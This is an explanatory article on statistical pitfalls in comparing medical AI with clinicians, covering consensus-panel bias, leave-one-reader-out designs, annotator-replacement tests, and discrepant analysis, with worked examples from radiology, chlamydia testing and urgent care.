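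Experts might be harder to sway than online workers, but the evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar effect only in inexperienced readers. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, they called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, but 30 readings are too few to show that experts are immune.

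Some teams have experts correct the AI's work instead of having them start from scratch. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), one senior and two junior retina specialists corrected an AI's outlines of lesions on 16 photographs. About 90% of the lesions in the corrected maps came from the AI. The specialists redrew the edges of four and left 444 unchanged. Their maps overlapped by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 when three senior specialists drew lesions by hand.

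The comparison is rough because the two groups had only one member in common. The specialists also rejected some of the AI's outlines, and at least one specialist deleted 13 of the 14 cotton-wool spots (pale patches on the retina) that the AI had drawn. But high agreement among people who start from the same drawing is weak evidence that the drawing is correct. Anyone who used these maps to test the same AI would score nearly every outline it drew as fully correct.

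Radiologists also disagreed with labels suggested by language models in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026). On 619 of 1,000 X-rays, most of them rejected at least part of the suggested labels. That is reassuring, but a radiologist can reject many suggestions and still be swayed by others.

### Labels taken from written reports

Many large collections of scans have no panel. Instead, software extracts labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels can contain the radiologists' mistakes as well as the software's. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a report that the software labelled as pneumonia even though it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". They warn that developers often train and test a model on labels from the same software,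 so the model can score higher by repeating such mistakes.

Language models can correct some of the errors in labels taken from radiology reports. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from a public collection. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, and when radiologists checked 97 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-5.4 on 72. But even a model that made no mistakes could only recover what the report contains, so if the radiologist missed a tumour, the label will be wrong too.

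Different language models may also misread a report in the same way. *Med-AR* (2026) found high agreement among the labels that seven models extracted from chest X-ray reports (average kappa about 0.83), but cautions that errors common to all seven could go unnoticed. This matters most when the model under test is a language model. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also found that language models agreed more with each other than with human coders. Picking the model that best matched the humans did not reduce this bias.

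*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) ranked more than 30 models by two sets of labels for the same 650 chest X-rays. Radiologists made one set from the images alone and, separately, the other from the written reports. Many of the strongest models had trained on labels that software extracted from the same hospital's reports. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the model that ranked first by the report labels ranked ninth by the image labels. Its AUC was 0.77 or 0.81 by the report labels, depending on which radiologist had read the reports, and 0.73 by the image labels.

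That is what we would expect if the model had learned the hospital's reporting habits. But the leading models had similar scores, so small differences moved them several places in the ranking. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, the models did better by the image labels (an average AUC of 0.77) than by the report labels (0.71), even though most had trained on reports. So training on one kind of label doesn't always produce a higher score on that kind. Radiologists read the test reports themselves, so these differences come from the reports, not from software misreading them.

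The two radiologists agreed far more on what a report meant (kappas of 0.80 to 0.94) than on what an image showed (0.15 to 0.67). A study that uses report labels can therefore look very reliable even though the high agreement shows only that the reports are easy to interpret.

### How to detect shared errors

The most direct check is to look at the model's answers on the cases the panel gets wrong, because overall accuracy hides the difference between models on these cases. A model with independent errors and a true accuracy of 95% would agree with the panel on 5% of them, while the imitator would agree on 95%.

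When nobody knows which labels are wrong, a second panel can relabel the test cases without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers. Researchers can then check whether the model matches the old labels less often on cases where the two panels disagree. A model that only imitated the first panel would match its labels equally often whether or not the second panel agreed. The knee X-rays showed such a drop, from 82% to 61%, but most of the disputed knees were doubtful cases where either label is defensible.

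Detecting anchoring requires some labellers to work without suggestions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labelling with and without suggestions on collections of everyday images. Labellers leaned towards the suggested answer in some collections, but hardly or not at all in KITTI, a set of street scenes. A team that wants to use AI suggestions should therefore measure the effect on a sample of its own cases.

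Developers can also take training and test labels from different sources, so that learning one source's quirks doesn't raise a model's score. Testing at another hospital is less informative, because the patients and scanners change along with the labels. Relabelling the same test images changes only the labels, so a large fall in the score suggests that the model had learned the original labellers' quirks.

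These checks miss any mistake that both panels make. Radiologists who learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same faint sign, and so may a model that learned from them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for AI systems that judge in place of people, calls bias shared by humans and AI "a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations".

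## Are clinicians favoured when they are compared with a consensus they helped form?

Yes, clinicians are favoured because they help choose the label they are scored against, and the AI does not. In the running example, three readers are each right on 80% of cases and make independent errors. Each matches the three-person majority on 84% of cases. An equally skilled outsider, such as an AI, matches it on 73.8%.

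The gap comes entirely from the 32% of cases on which the other two members disagree. In these cases the third member casts the deciding vote and therefore always matches the label. The outsider agrees with that member on only 68% of them, and the other 32%, about 10% of all cases, make up the gap. An AI that was right on 90% of cases would match the label on 81.7%, so a study would rank it below clinicians who make twice as many mistakes. It would need a true accuracy of about 93% to equal the clinicians' score.

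Larger panels reduce the bias because a single member's vote decides the label less often. On a five-member panel, a member matches the majority on 81.4% of cases, while an equally skilled outsider does so on 76.5%. But most of the panels that Bertens and colleagues reviewed had only two or three members.

Panels that reach consensus by discussion have the same problem. Krause and colleagues scored three retina specialists against grades that the same three had settled by discussion. If all three agreed from the start, they never discussed the photograph, so each was marked correct even if all of them were wrong. The three general ophthalmologists in that study did not help set the grades, so part of the specialists' lead over them may be an artefact.

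The simplest remedy is to keep the clinicians who are compared with the AI off the panel. Huh and colleagues had seven experts set the label and compared the AI with ten other radiologists. This takes a lot of radiologists, and many studies have only three or four.

### Leaving one reader out

A leave-one-reader-out comparison lets the same few clinicians act as both readers and panel. With three readers, A, B and C, it works like this:

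1. Set A aside and make a label for each case from B's and C's answers.
2. Score both A and the AI against those labels.
3. Do the same with B set aside, then with C set aside.
4. Average the readers' three scores, average the AI's three scores, and compare the two averages.

When the two remaining readers disagree, there is no majority, so the study needs a rule, such as picking one of their answers at random. With random picks, the full set of labels in the running example is correct in 80% of cases. The excluded reader matches these labels 68% of the time, and so does an equally skilled AI.

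Researchers can easily get the second step wrong by scoring the AI against all three readers, even though they scored each reader against only the other two. They may do this because the AI was never on the panel. The three-person majority is right more often than the two-person label, so it is easier to match. The AI then scores 73.8% and the readers score 68%, and the bias now favours the AI.

| Design | Reader's score | Equally skilled AI's score | True accuracy the AI needs to draw level |
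|---|---|---|---|
| Both against all three readers | 84% | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| Reader against the other two, AI against all three | 68% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Both against the same pairs | 68% | 68% | 80% |

Only the last design gives equal scores when the AI and the readers are equally good. With four readers, excluding one leaves three, who can't tie on a yes/no question.

The scores from a fair comparison mean little on their own. The readers' score drops from 84% to 68% between the first and last rows, although their answers are the same. A true lead of 15 points also shrinks to nine, whereas it shrinks only to 12 against a full panel of three other clinicians.

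### CheXNet and its four radiologists

CheXNet, a Stanford model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, is the best-known case. The model is long out of date, but the argument over its scoring is still instructive. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) had four radiologists label 420 X-rays independently. They had between 4 and 28 years' experience and knew nothing about the patients or how common pneumonia was in the sample.

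The Stanford ML Group, which built CheXNet, describes a leave-one-reader-out comparison on its project page. It scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of every possible group of three. The latest version of the paper replaces the majority vote with pairwise comparisons of labels. Each radiologist gets four F1 scores, one against each of the other three radiologists and one against CheXNet. CheXNet also gets four, one against each radiologist. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, only just excluded zero.

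Scoring radiologists partly on their agreement with CheXNet, the model they were competing against, seems odd, but it did not inflate CheXNet's lead. The F1 between two sets of labels is the same whichever set counts as the truth, so we can calculate from the published averages that two radiologists matched each other with an average F1 of about 0.37. Leaving CheXNet out of the radiologists' scores would have increased its lead from about 0.05 to about 0.065.

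The paper's abstract describes a level "exceeding practicing radiologists", which is too strong, because CheXNet beat the average of four people and one of the four scored higher than it did, at 0.442. Gichoya and Borstelmann identify that person as the chest specialist in *Will the computer see you now*, their summary of a January 2018 online discussion between radiologists, AI researchers and most of the CheXNet team. They report that an earlier version of the CheXNet paper had scored the radiologists unfairly. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, one of the critics, praised the team for correcting it.

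Critics also questioned the labels. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from fever, cough and blood cultures as well as from X-rays, and on an X-ray it is hard to tell pus from blood, other fluid or collapsed lung. The four radiologists had no information about the patients, so they could only judge whether an X-ray looked like pneumonia. F1 tends to be low for uncommon findings, but a score of 0.37 still suggests that they often disagreed.

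Oakden-Rayner also looked at several hundred images from the collection used to train CheXNet, whose labels software had extracted from written reports. He judged only 30% to 40% of the pneumonia labels to be accurate. That does not undermine the comparison, because the radiologists labelled the test images by eye. CheXNet's answers matched a typical radiologist's more closely than another radiologist's did, but nobody checked whether it was better at finding pneumonia.

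### Two standards for one set of sleep recordings

A study can also favour each side in turn. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers marked arousals in overnight sleep recordings. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The team also ran an AI on the recordings and used two reference standards.

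One standard was a consensus made from the human scorers' marks, not the AI's. Software grouped marks that were close together in time, then estimated how reliable each scorer was and which groups were real arousals. The other standard was a set of clinical annotations from the same collection that the AI had trained on.

Kraft and colleagues chose the second standard as their main one and found that the AI significantly outperformed unaided scorers. The AI may well be good at the task, but scorers at different institutions often disagree about arousals. A model that had learned one institution's conventions would therefore beat scorers from elsewhere on that institution's labels, even if those conventions were no better than theirs. Comparison with the human consensus doesn't show whether the AI is better either, unless the team rebuilds the consensus without each scorer's marks before evaluating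 that scorer.

### Interchangeability

Radiologists face a similar problem when they want to replace one type of scan with another. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard method*, discuss four studies that tried to show that radiologists can leave out one of the usual sets of images when they examine a worn spine with MRI.

One of the four studies used the full examination as the reference standard for the shorter one. Omoumi and Obuchowski object that this greatly exaggerates the shorter examination's accuracy, because the two share errors. Another study found poor agreement between the two examinations on some findings, with a kappa as low as 0.39. But it did not report how often readers agreed with their own earlier readings, so the poor agreement may have been due to inconsistent reading rather than the shorter examination.

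The fourth study tested for interchangeability, which needs no reference standard. Researchers measure how often readers agree when they all use the current test, and how often a result from the new test agrees with a result from the current one. If the new test adds no more disagreement than a limit set beforehand, and the disagreements are of a similar kind, the two tests are interchangeable. Barnhart and Haber compare the idea to bioequivalence, the standard regulators use to decide whether two versions of a drug act alike.

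Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests*, give a formula for the extra disagreement. In simplified notation, let *T* be a patient's result on the new test, let *R* and *R′* be two readers' results on the current one, and let E stand for the average over patients:

γ = E(*T* − *R*)² − E(*R′* − *R*)²

The tests are interchangeable if γ is no greater than the limit. For a yes/no question coded as 1 and 0, each squared difference is 1 when two answers differ and 0 when they match, so γ is the rate at which the AI and a reader disagree minus the rate at which two readers disagree. In the running example, two readers disagree on 32% of cases. An equally skilled AI also disagrees with a reader on 32%, so γ is zero. An AI that is right on only 70% of cases disagrees with a reader on 38%, so γ is six percentage points, and the AI would not count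 as interchangeable in a study with a limit of five.

Each comparison involves only one other person, so nobody is compared with their own vote and the size of the panel doesn't matter. HealthBench compares GPT-4.1 with pairs of physicians in much the same way, though without a limit fixed in advance.

Obuchowski and her co-authors distinguish interchangeability from the less demanding standard of replacement, which requires two tests to perform equally well overall but allows them to give different results for the same patient. Omoumi and Obuchowski add that a new method must serve every purpose the old one served. The images that the spine studies proposed dropping, for example, also help radiologists find disease in the bone marrow. Similarly, an AI that is interchangeable with radiologists only for pneumonia cannot take over the whole reading if they would also have noticed a broken rib.

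### The Alternative Annotator Test

Machine-learning researchers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to label data or grade answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-reader-out comparison into a formal test of whether this replacement is justified. They recommend at least three human readers, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

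1. Set one reader aside. For each case, work out what share of the remaining readers gave the same answer as the AI, and what share gave the same answer as the reader who was set aside.
2. Find the AI's advantage probability, which is the share of cases on which the AI matches the remaining readers at least as well as the excluded reader does. Find the excluded reader's advantage probability in the same way. A tie counts for both.
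3. Subtract a cost allowance, written ε, from the reader's advantage probability, and use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's is significantly higher than the result.
4. Repeat this for every reader and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of readers the AI has beaten. The AI passes if this is at least half.

Suppose the AI and two of the other three readers call an X-ray diseased, while the excluded reader and the third call it healthy. The AI matches two of the three and the excluded reader matches one, so the case counts only in the AI's favour. For numerical ratings, the test measures how far the AI's rating and the excluded reader's rating are from those of the other three, instead of whether they match.

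The correction in the fourth step is needed because an AI that is compared with several readers may beat one of them by luck. The tests are also related, since each reader helps to judge all the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for related tests and keeps the expected share of wins that are false at or below 5%. With three readers, it sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 respectively. The AI counts as beating the reader with the largest p-value that is within its own limit, and every reader with a smaller p-value.

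Calderon and colleagues compare several models by averaging each model's advantage probability over all the readers. This average is easy to misread because ties count in favour of both the AI and the reader. In the running example, an AI exactly as good as the readers has an advantage probability of 0.89, and so does each reader.

The cost allowance lets the AI be somewhat worse than a person because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the readers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for online crowd workers. The allowance is therefore largest where expertise is most expensive, as in medicine, and 0.2 can be very generous. If the AI in the running example were replaced by a coin toss, its advantage probability would be 0.74, compared with 0.92 for each reader, and the gap of 0.18 is within the allowance. The coin would usually fail with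 100 cases but would pass with several thousand.

Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance when readers agree poorly, as these three do (kappa 0.36). Given enough cases, an AI would need to be right more than 63% of the time to pass with an allowance of 0.1, and more than 80% of the time with no allowance, which would require it to be better than the readers. A report that an AI "passed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the allowance.

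Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models from 2024, using ten datasets. One contained photographs of skin lesions, on which six undergraduates had rated features such as asymmetry and the number of colours. With an allowance of 0.15, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students and GPT-4o beat none. The models did well on colour and poorly on shape. Because no dermatologist took part, even beating all six students would only justify using the model in place of another student.

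A model can also pass by always giving the most common answer. In a collection of graded summaries, the majority rating for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89% of cases, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model answering 5 every time would pass. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease, where "healthy" would nearly always match the consensus. Calderon and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to cases with rarer labels, so that each label counts equally.

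### What AltRA-Test changes

The Alternative Annotator Test works best when the same people label every case. This is rare in large collections, because whoever is on duty labels each scan. *AltRA-Test*, a November 2026 successor with three of the same authors, does not require this and can be run without knowing who gave which label.

The new test draws a random sample of cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then forms a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the AI's, and measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. It repeats this several hundred times. The AI passes if the mixed panel's agreement, plus an allowance, is higher than the human panel's in at least 95% of the repetitions.

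The allowance now depends on the data. By default, it is a tenth of the human disagreement, measured as the gap between the panel's alpha and 1. In the running example, the panel's alpha is 0.36, so the allowance is 0.064. Given enough cases, an AI would need to be right more than 72% of the time to pass, so deciding by coin flip would fail. This threshold is much more sensible than that of the original test with an allowance of 0.2.

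In simulations with known right answers, *AltRA-Test* separated better models from worse ones more reliably than the original. With 200 cases, it passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The researchers then ran it on 18 models and 20 real collections, none of them clinical. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Passing depended more on the task than on the model, as every model passed when guessing the star ratings of restaurant reviews and none passed when judging how persuasive an argument was.

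Passing the test means little when the humans hardly agree. Models that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also offer a stricter version for studies of how opinions vary, which fails any AI that raises the panel's agreement too much. That version would be a poor choice for medical AI, because it could reject a model for being more accurate than the doctors.

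### What a win means

An AI that wins a fair comparison is closer to the group's opinion than a typical member is. If its errors are independent of the readers', it is also right more often than they are, because being right is then the only way to agree with them more. One of the collections used for *AltRA-Test* allows a check on this because its photographs of animals and vehicles have established labels. Human labellers were right 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

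Medical images are harder to classify than pictures of frogs, though. If an AI shares more errors with the readers than they share with one another, it can score higher than they do without being more accurate. In the running example, an AI that is right on 75% of cases, with errors independent of the readers', would be wrong together with any one reader on 5% of cases. It would agree with that reader 65% of the time, whereas two readers agree 68% of the time. If the AI and the reader were both wrong on 6.5% of cases instead, their agreement would also be 68%. With a few more shared errors, the AI would score higher than the readers despite making more mistakes.

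Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test copies the majority vote. The copy ties with the excluded reader if that reader voted with the majority, and otherwise scores higher because it agrees with more of the remaining readers. It never scores lower, so its advantage probability is exactly 1 against every reader. In the running example, the copy agrees with each reader on 84% of cases and is right on 89.6%. A perfect AI is right on every case but agrees with each reader on only 80%, so it appears further from the group than the copy does.

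A real model can come close to the copy only where the readers' mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Tests like these also penalise an AI that agrees with a minority of readers who have noticed something the others miss. *AltRA-Test* simulated panels with two factions and found that an AI that sided with the smaller faction rarely passed if the larger one dominated, even when it applied the smaller faction's view more consistently than the humans did.

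Testing whether a model outperforms people requires a different reference standard. For this, Calderon and colleagues replace the remaining readers with known correct answers and set the cost allowance to zero. They still use the winning rate, because an average can mislead even when the answers are known. If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and a model scores 70, the model beats their average of 60 but outscores only one of them.

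## What goes wrong when only the disagreements between AI and panel are reviewed?

Investigators can try to correct the panel's mistakes by reviewing only the cases on which the AI and the panel disagree. If a senior radiologist agrees with the AI, they change the label and recalculate the scores. Researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. It saves a lot of work, because an AI and a panel usually agree on most cases. But the review can only turn disagreements into agreements, so the AI's score can rise but not fall.

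Suppose an AI disagrees with a panel on 100 of 1,000 cases, which gives it a measured accuracy of 90%. The investigators settle each disagreement by tossing a coin. On average, 50 of the tosses favor the AI, and changing those 50 labels raises its measured accuracy to 95%, even though the tosses provide no information about the patients. The FDA also warns that a coin flip would improve apparent agreement. The panel's original answers would match 95% of the new labels too, so the coin doesn't put the AI ahead of the panel, but anyone who saw only the AI's score would think it had improved.

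### The chlamydia dispute

The method became controversial in the 1990s, when researchers used it to evaluate new DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The reference standard was cell culture, which misses some infections, so a DNA test that found them would seem to give false positives, much as the melioidosis test did. Researchers therefore retested the specimens that were positive on the DNA test but negative on culture.

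| | Reference: positive | Reference: negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test: positive | *a* | *b* |
| New test: negative | *c* | *d* |

Before any retesting, measured sensitivity is *a*/(*a* + *c*) and measured specificity is *d*/(*b* + *d*). If the retest finds that *b*₁ of the *b* specimens came from infected people, the figures become

revised sensitivity = (*a* + *b*₁) / (*a* + *b*₁ + *c*)

revised specificity = *d* / (*d* + *b* − *b*₁)

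Neither figure can be lower than before. Some investigators also retest the *c* specimens and move the uninfected ones to *d*, which can only raise both figures further.

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that the accuracy estimates are too high even if the retest is perfect, and that nobody should evaluate a test this way. The retest adds infections that the new test found and culture missed, but people whose infections both tests missed still count as healthy. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, likewise found that the bias is usually upward. Its size depends on how accurate all three tests are and, especially for sensitivity and positive predictive value, on whether abnormal specimens are rare.

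*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defended the method. It concluded that, for DNA tests compared with culture, the bias in specificity is small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. The estimate of sensitivity was less reliable because it depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower.

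In a made-up example, 1,000 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture detects 80% of infections, and the new test detects 90% and has a specificity of 99%. The two tests' errors are independent. A perfect test is used to recheck everyone who is positive on the new test and negative on culture.

| | True value | Against culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture's specificity is 100% | | | |
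| New test's sensitivity | 90% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| New test's specificity | 99% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Culture's specificity is 99% | | | |
| New test's sensitivity | 90% | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| New test's specificity | 99% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

The revised specificity is almost exactly right in both cases. The revised sensitivity is slightly too high in the first case and nearly six points too low in the second, where culture wrongly identifies 90 healthy people as infected. The new test correctly gives 89 of them a negative result, but nobody rechecks them, so they count as infections it missed.

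Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, similarly concluded that discrepant analysis raises the original figures, but that the revised ones may be closer to the truth or further from it. An investigator can't tell which has happened without knowing how often the two tests are both wrong on the same case.

In an FDA example, correcting only the disagreements makes things worse. A new test and an imperfect comparator disagree on 9 of 220 patients, and a perfect test resolves all nine.

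| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test against the comparator | 90.9% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| After discrepant analysis | 97.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| New test's true accuracy | 86.3% | 99.4% | 96.4% |

Both tests had missed the same six patients and wrongly flagged the same healthy one. These shared errors had already made the original sensitivity too high, and the review raised it further. The FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution".

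Researchers kept reviewing only the disagreements after the dispute over this practice ended. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, an evaluation in Chinese hospitals, compared the Xpert test with one made by Roche. The two tests gave different chlamydia results on 11 urine samples, and DNA sequencing agreed with Xpert on only three, fewer than expected by chance. The investigators still reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98.3% for Xpert after discrepant resolution.

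### What the disagreements can settle

When two tests disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases add equally to their true accuracy. The gap between them is therefore

(disagreements the new test wins − disagreements it loses) / all cases

In the FDA's example, the new test is right in eight disagreements and wrong in one, a net gain of 7 correct results out of 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The full data give the same difference, with a true accuracy of 96.4% for the new test and 93.2% for the comparator.

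The FDA cautions that such a review can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. That is too strict for the gap in overall accuracy among the patients studied, but correct for relative error rates. In the disagreements alone, the new test makes 1 error and the comparator makes 8, but adding the 7 errors they share brings the totals to 8 and 15.

All of this assumes that the reviewers settle the disagreements correctly. If they lean towards the AI, the gap between the AI's and the panel's scores is wrong, as well as the scores themselves.

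### Ninety-five CT scans

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used discrepant analysis to compare an AI with radiologists' reports on pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The AI was commercial software from Aidoc, run on CT scans from 3,316 consecutive patients at a Dutch academic hospital. A radiologist or a qualified resident had already reported each scan without AI help.

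The AI and the reports agreed that 633 patients had a clot and 2,588 did not, and the team accepted these answers as correct. A chest radiologist and another doctor independently reviewed the remaining 95 scans, and a cardiothoracic radiologist decided when they disagreed. By this standard, the AI and the reports had sensitivities of 96.8% and 91.6% and specificities of 99.9% and 99.7%, respectively.

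Nobody rechecked the 2,588 scans that both the reports and the AI had cleared. The reports missed 60 clots and the AI missed 23. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to have missed only about two (60 × 23 / 633). The real number is probably higher, because most of the known misses were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where a clot is hard for anyone to see. The 633 positives they agreed on may also include errors, since Langius-Wiffen and colleagues note that radiologists often overdiagnose small clots.

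| | AI's sensitivity | Reports' sensitivity | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 96.8% | 91.6% | 5.2 |
| If 1% of joint negatives had a clot | 93.4% | 88.4% | 5.0 |
| If 5% of joint positives had no clot | 96.6% | 91.2% | 5.4 |

The team argued that errors shared by the AI and the reports would not affect the comparison, which is very nearly true. These errors could easily make the sensitivities a few points too high, but they barely change the difference between the AI and the reports.

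The reviewers are a bigger concern, because all three could see the report and the AI's output, including maps that marked the suspected clots. They confirmed 60 of the 62 clots flagged only by the AI, but 23 of the 32 flagged only in the report. (The published errors add up to 94, so one scan is missing from this count.) The AI may have been right more often, but the marks may also have swayed the reviewers, and 46 of the 60 AI-only clots they confirmed were in the smallest branches.

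The AI's lead in sensitivity would disappear only if 37 of those 60 verdicts were wrong and there was no clot, which seems unlikely. Its lead in specificity would disappear if just seven were wrong, because the AI would then have nine false alarms, the same number as the reports.

A study by Cheikh and colleagues, which Langius-Wiffen and colleagues cite, gives some reason to doubt the lead in specificity. Cheikh and colleagues tested the same software on 1,202 scans and measured its specificity at 95.8%, against 99.1% for radiologists. Their reviewer could see the AI's output too. The Dutch study is therefore decent evidence that the software catches clots that routine reports miss, but weak evidence that it raises fewer false alarms. It compared the AI with one clinician's report per scan, so it doesn't show how the AI would do against a panel.

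### An urgent-care clinic that checked the agreements

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed some of the agreements as well. It studied 461 visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group with K Health, the company that developed the AI. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat, and the AI suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

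The team counted a visit as an agreement only if the AI and the physician matched on all of these points, down to the dose of a drug. They agreed on 262 visits and differed on 199. Four experienced physician adjudicators scored all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements. Each sampled agreement counted about three times (262/85) in the totals, so that the sample represented all 262.

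Two adjudicators independently rated the AI's recommendations and the physician's decisions for each visit as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their ratings for either differed by more than one step, a third adjudicator joined them to discuss the case. The adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician in 11.3%, and they tied in the rest.

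About 5% of visits were ties in which the adjudicators rated both the AI and the physician inadequate, or both potentially harmful. If the two had made the same recommendation in one of these visits, a review of the disagreements alone would have counted it as correct.

The sampling was sound, but the adjudicators knew which recommendations came from the AI because the two sets had different formats. That could have biased the scores in either direction, since some doctors distrust AI and others are impressed by it. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem. K Health paid for the study and its employees had a role in the adjudication, although the academic researchers controlled the analysis and conclusions.

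The scoring may also have favoured the AI because "optimal" meant an appropriate diagnosis and management that followed guidelines, and the AI's developers had built guideline-based rules into it. Adjudicators were supposed to allow for context, such as a patient's travel plans, but they had to recognise from a transcript that a physician had a good reason for departing from a guideline.

The adjudicators also found the disagreements hard to score. They needed a third opinion on 114 of the 199 disagreements, compared with 2 of the 85 agreements. The reported kappa of 0.76 doesn't measure how well they agreed initially, because it comes from the final scores, which they gave after discussing the difficult cases.

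The physicians' decisions were also not independent of the AI's. Physicians could see the AI's recommendations if they scrolled down, and nobody recorded whether they did. A physician who copied a bad recommendation would turn a disagreement into an agreement, which is another reason to review a sample of the agreements. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations because its confidence was low. It supports the claim that, when the AI gave recommendations, reviewers preferred them more often than the physicians'. But the study did not follow patients afterwards, so it is still unknown whether they would have done better on the AI's advice.

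### Correcting an answer key

Developers of AI benchmarks face the same problem when an official answer that differs from a model's turns out to be wrong. They should correct the answer key, but if they recheck only the answers they had marked wrong, the model's score can only rise, and any wrong answer that matches a wrong key still counts as correct.

Reviewing only the disagreements also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose developers investigate every disagreement between the key and model A, but don't do the same for model B. Each time A was right and the key was wrong, the key is corrected and A gains a point. On those items, B gains a point only if it gave the same answer as A, and loses one if it gave the key's original answer.

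In some subjects, experts have a much firmer check than a second opinion. If a model's answer to a physics calculation differs from the official one, physicists can settle the dispute by checking both derivations line by line, whoever wrote them, but radiologists have no equivalent check for a faint shadow on a scan.

Agreement is also better evidence in a calculation than in a yes/no diagnosis, because a long calculation can go wrong in many ways and independent mistakes will rarely lead to the same formula. A model and a physicist could still share a false assumption, so some of the answers they agree on are worth checking.

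### How to review both kinds of case

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues show how to combine the results. Reviewers examine some cases from each of the four cells of the table, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and record the share that truly have the disease, here called *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. Then

sensitivity = (*a*·*r*₁ + *b*·*r*₂) / (*a*·*r*₁ + *b*·*r*₂ + *c*·*r*₃ + *d*·*r*₄)

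Specificity is calculated the same way, using the healthy shares, 1 − *r*. Discrepant analysis that covers both kinds of disagreement in effect uses this formula with *r*₁ set to 1 and *r*₄ set to 0, without reviewing any cases from either cell.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with 3,000 invented specimens and a perfect test that examines 200 from each cell.

| | Specimens | Diseased among the 200 examined | Estimated diseased in the cell |
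|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Only the new test positive | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Only the reference positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Both tests negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test detected 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Its sensitivity against the imperfect reference was 90%, and resolving only the disagreements would have given 98.6%. Pooling the 800 results without weighting them would give 82%, because disagreements make up half of that sample but only about a quarter of the specimens.

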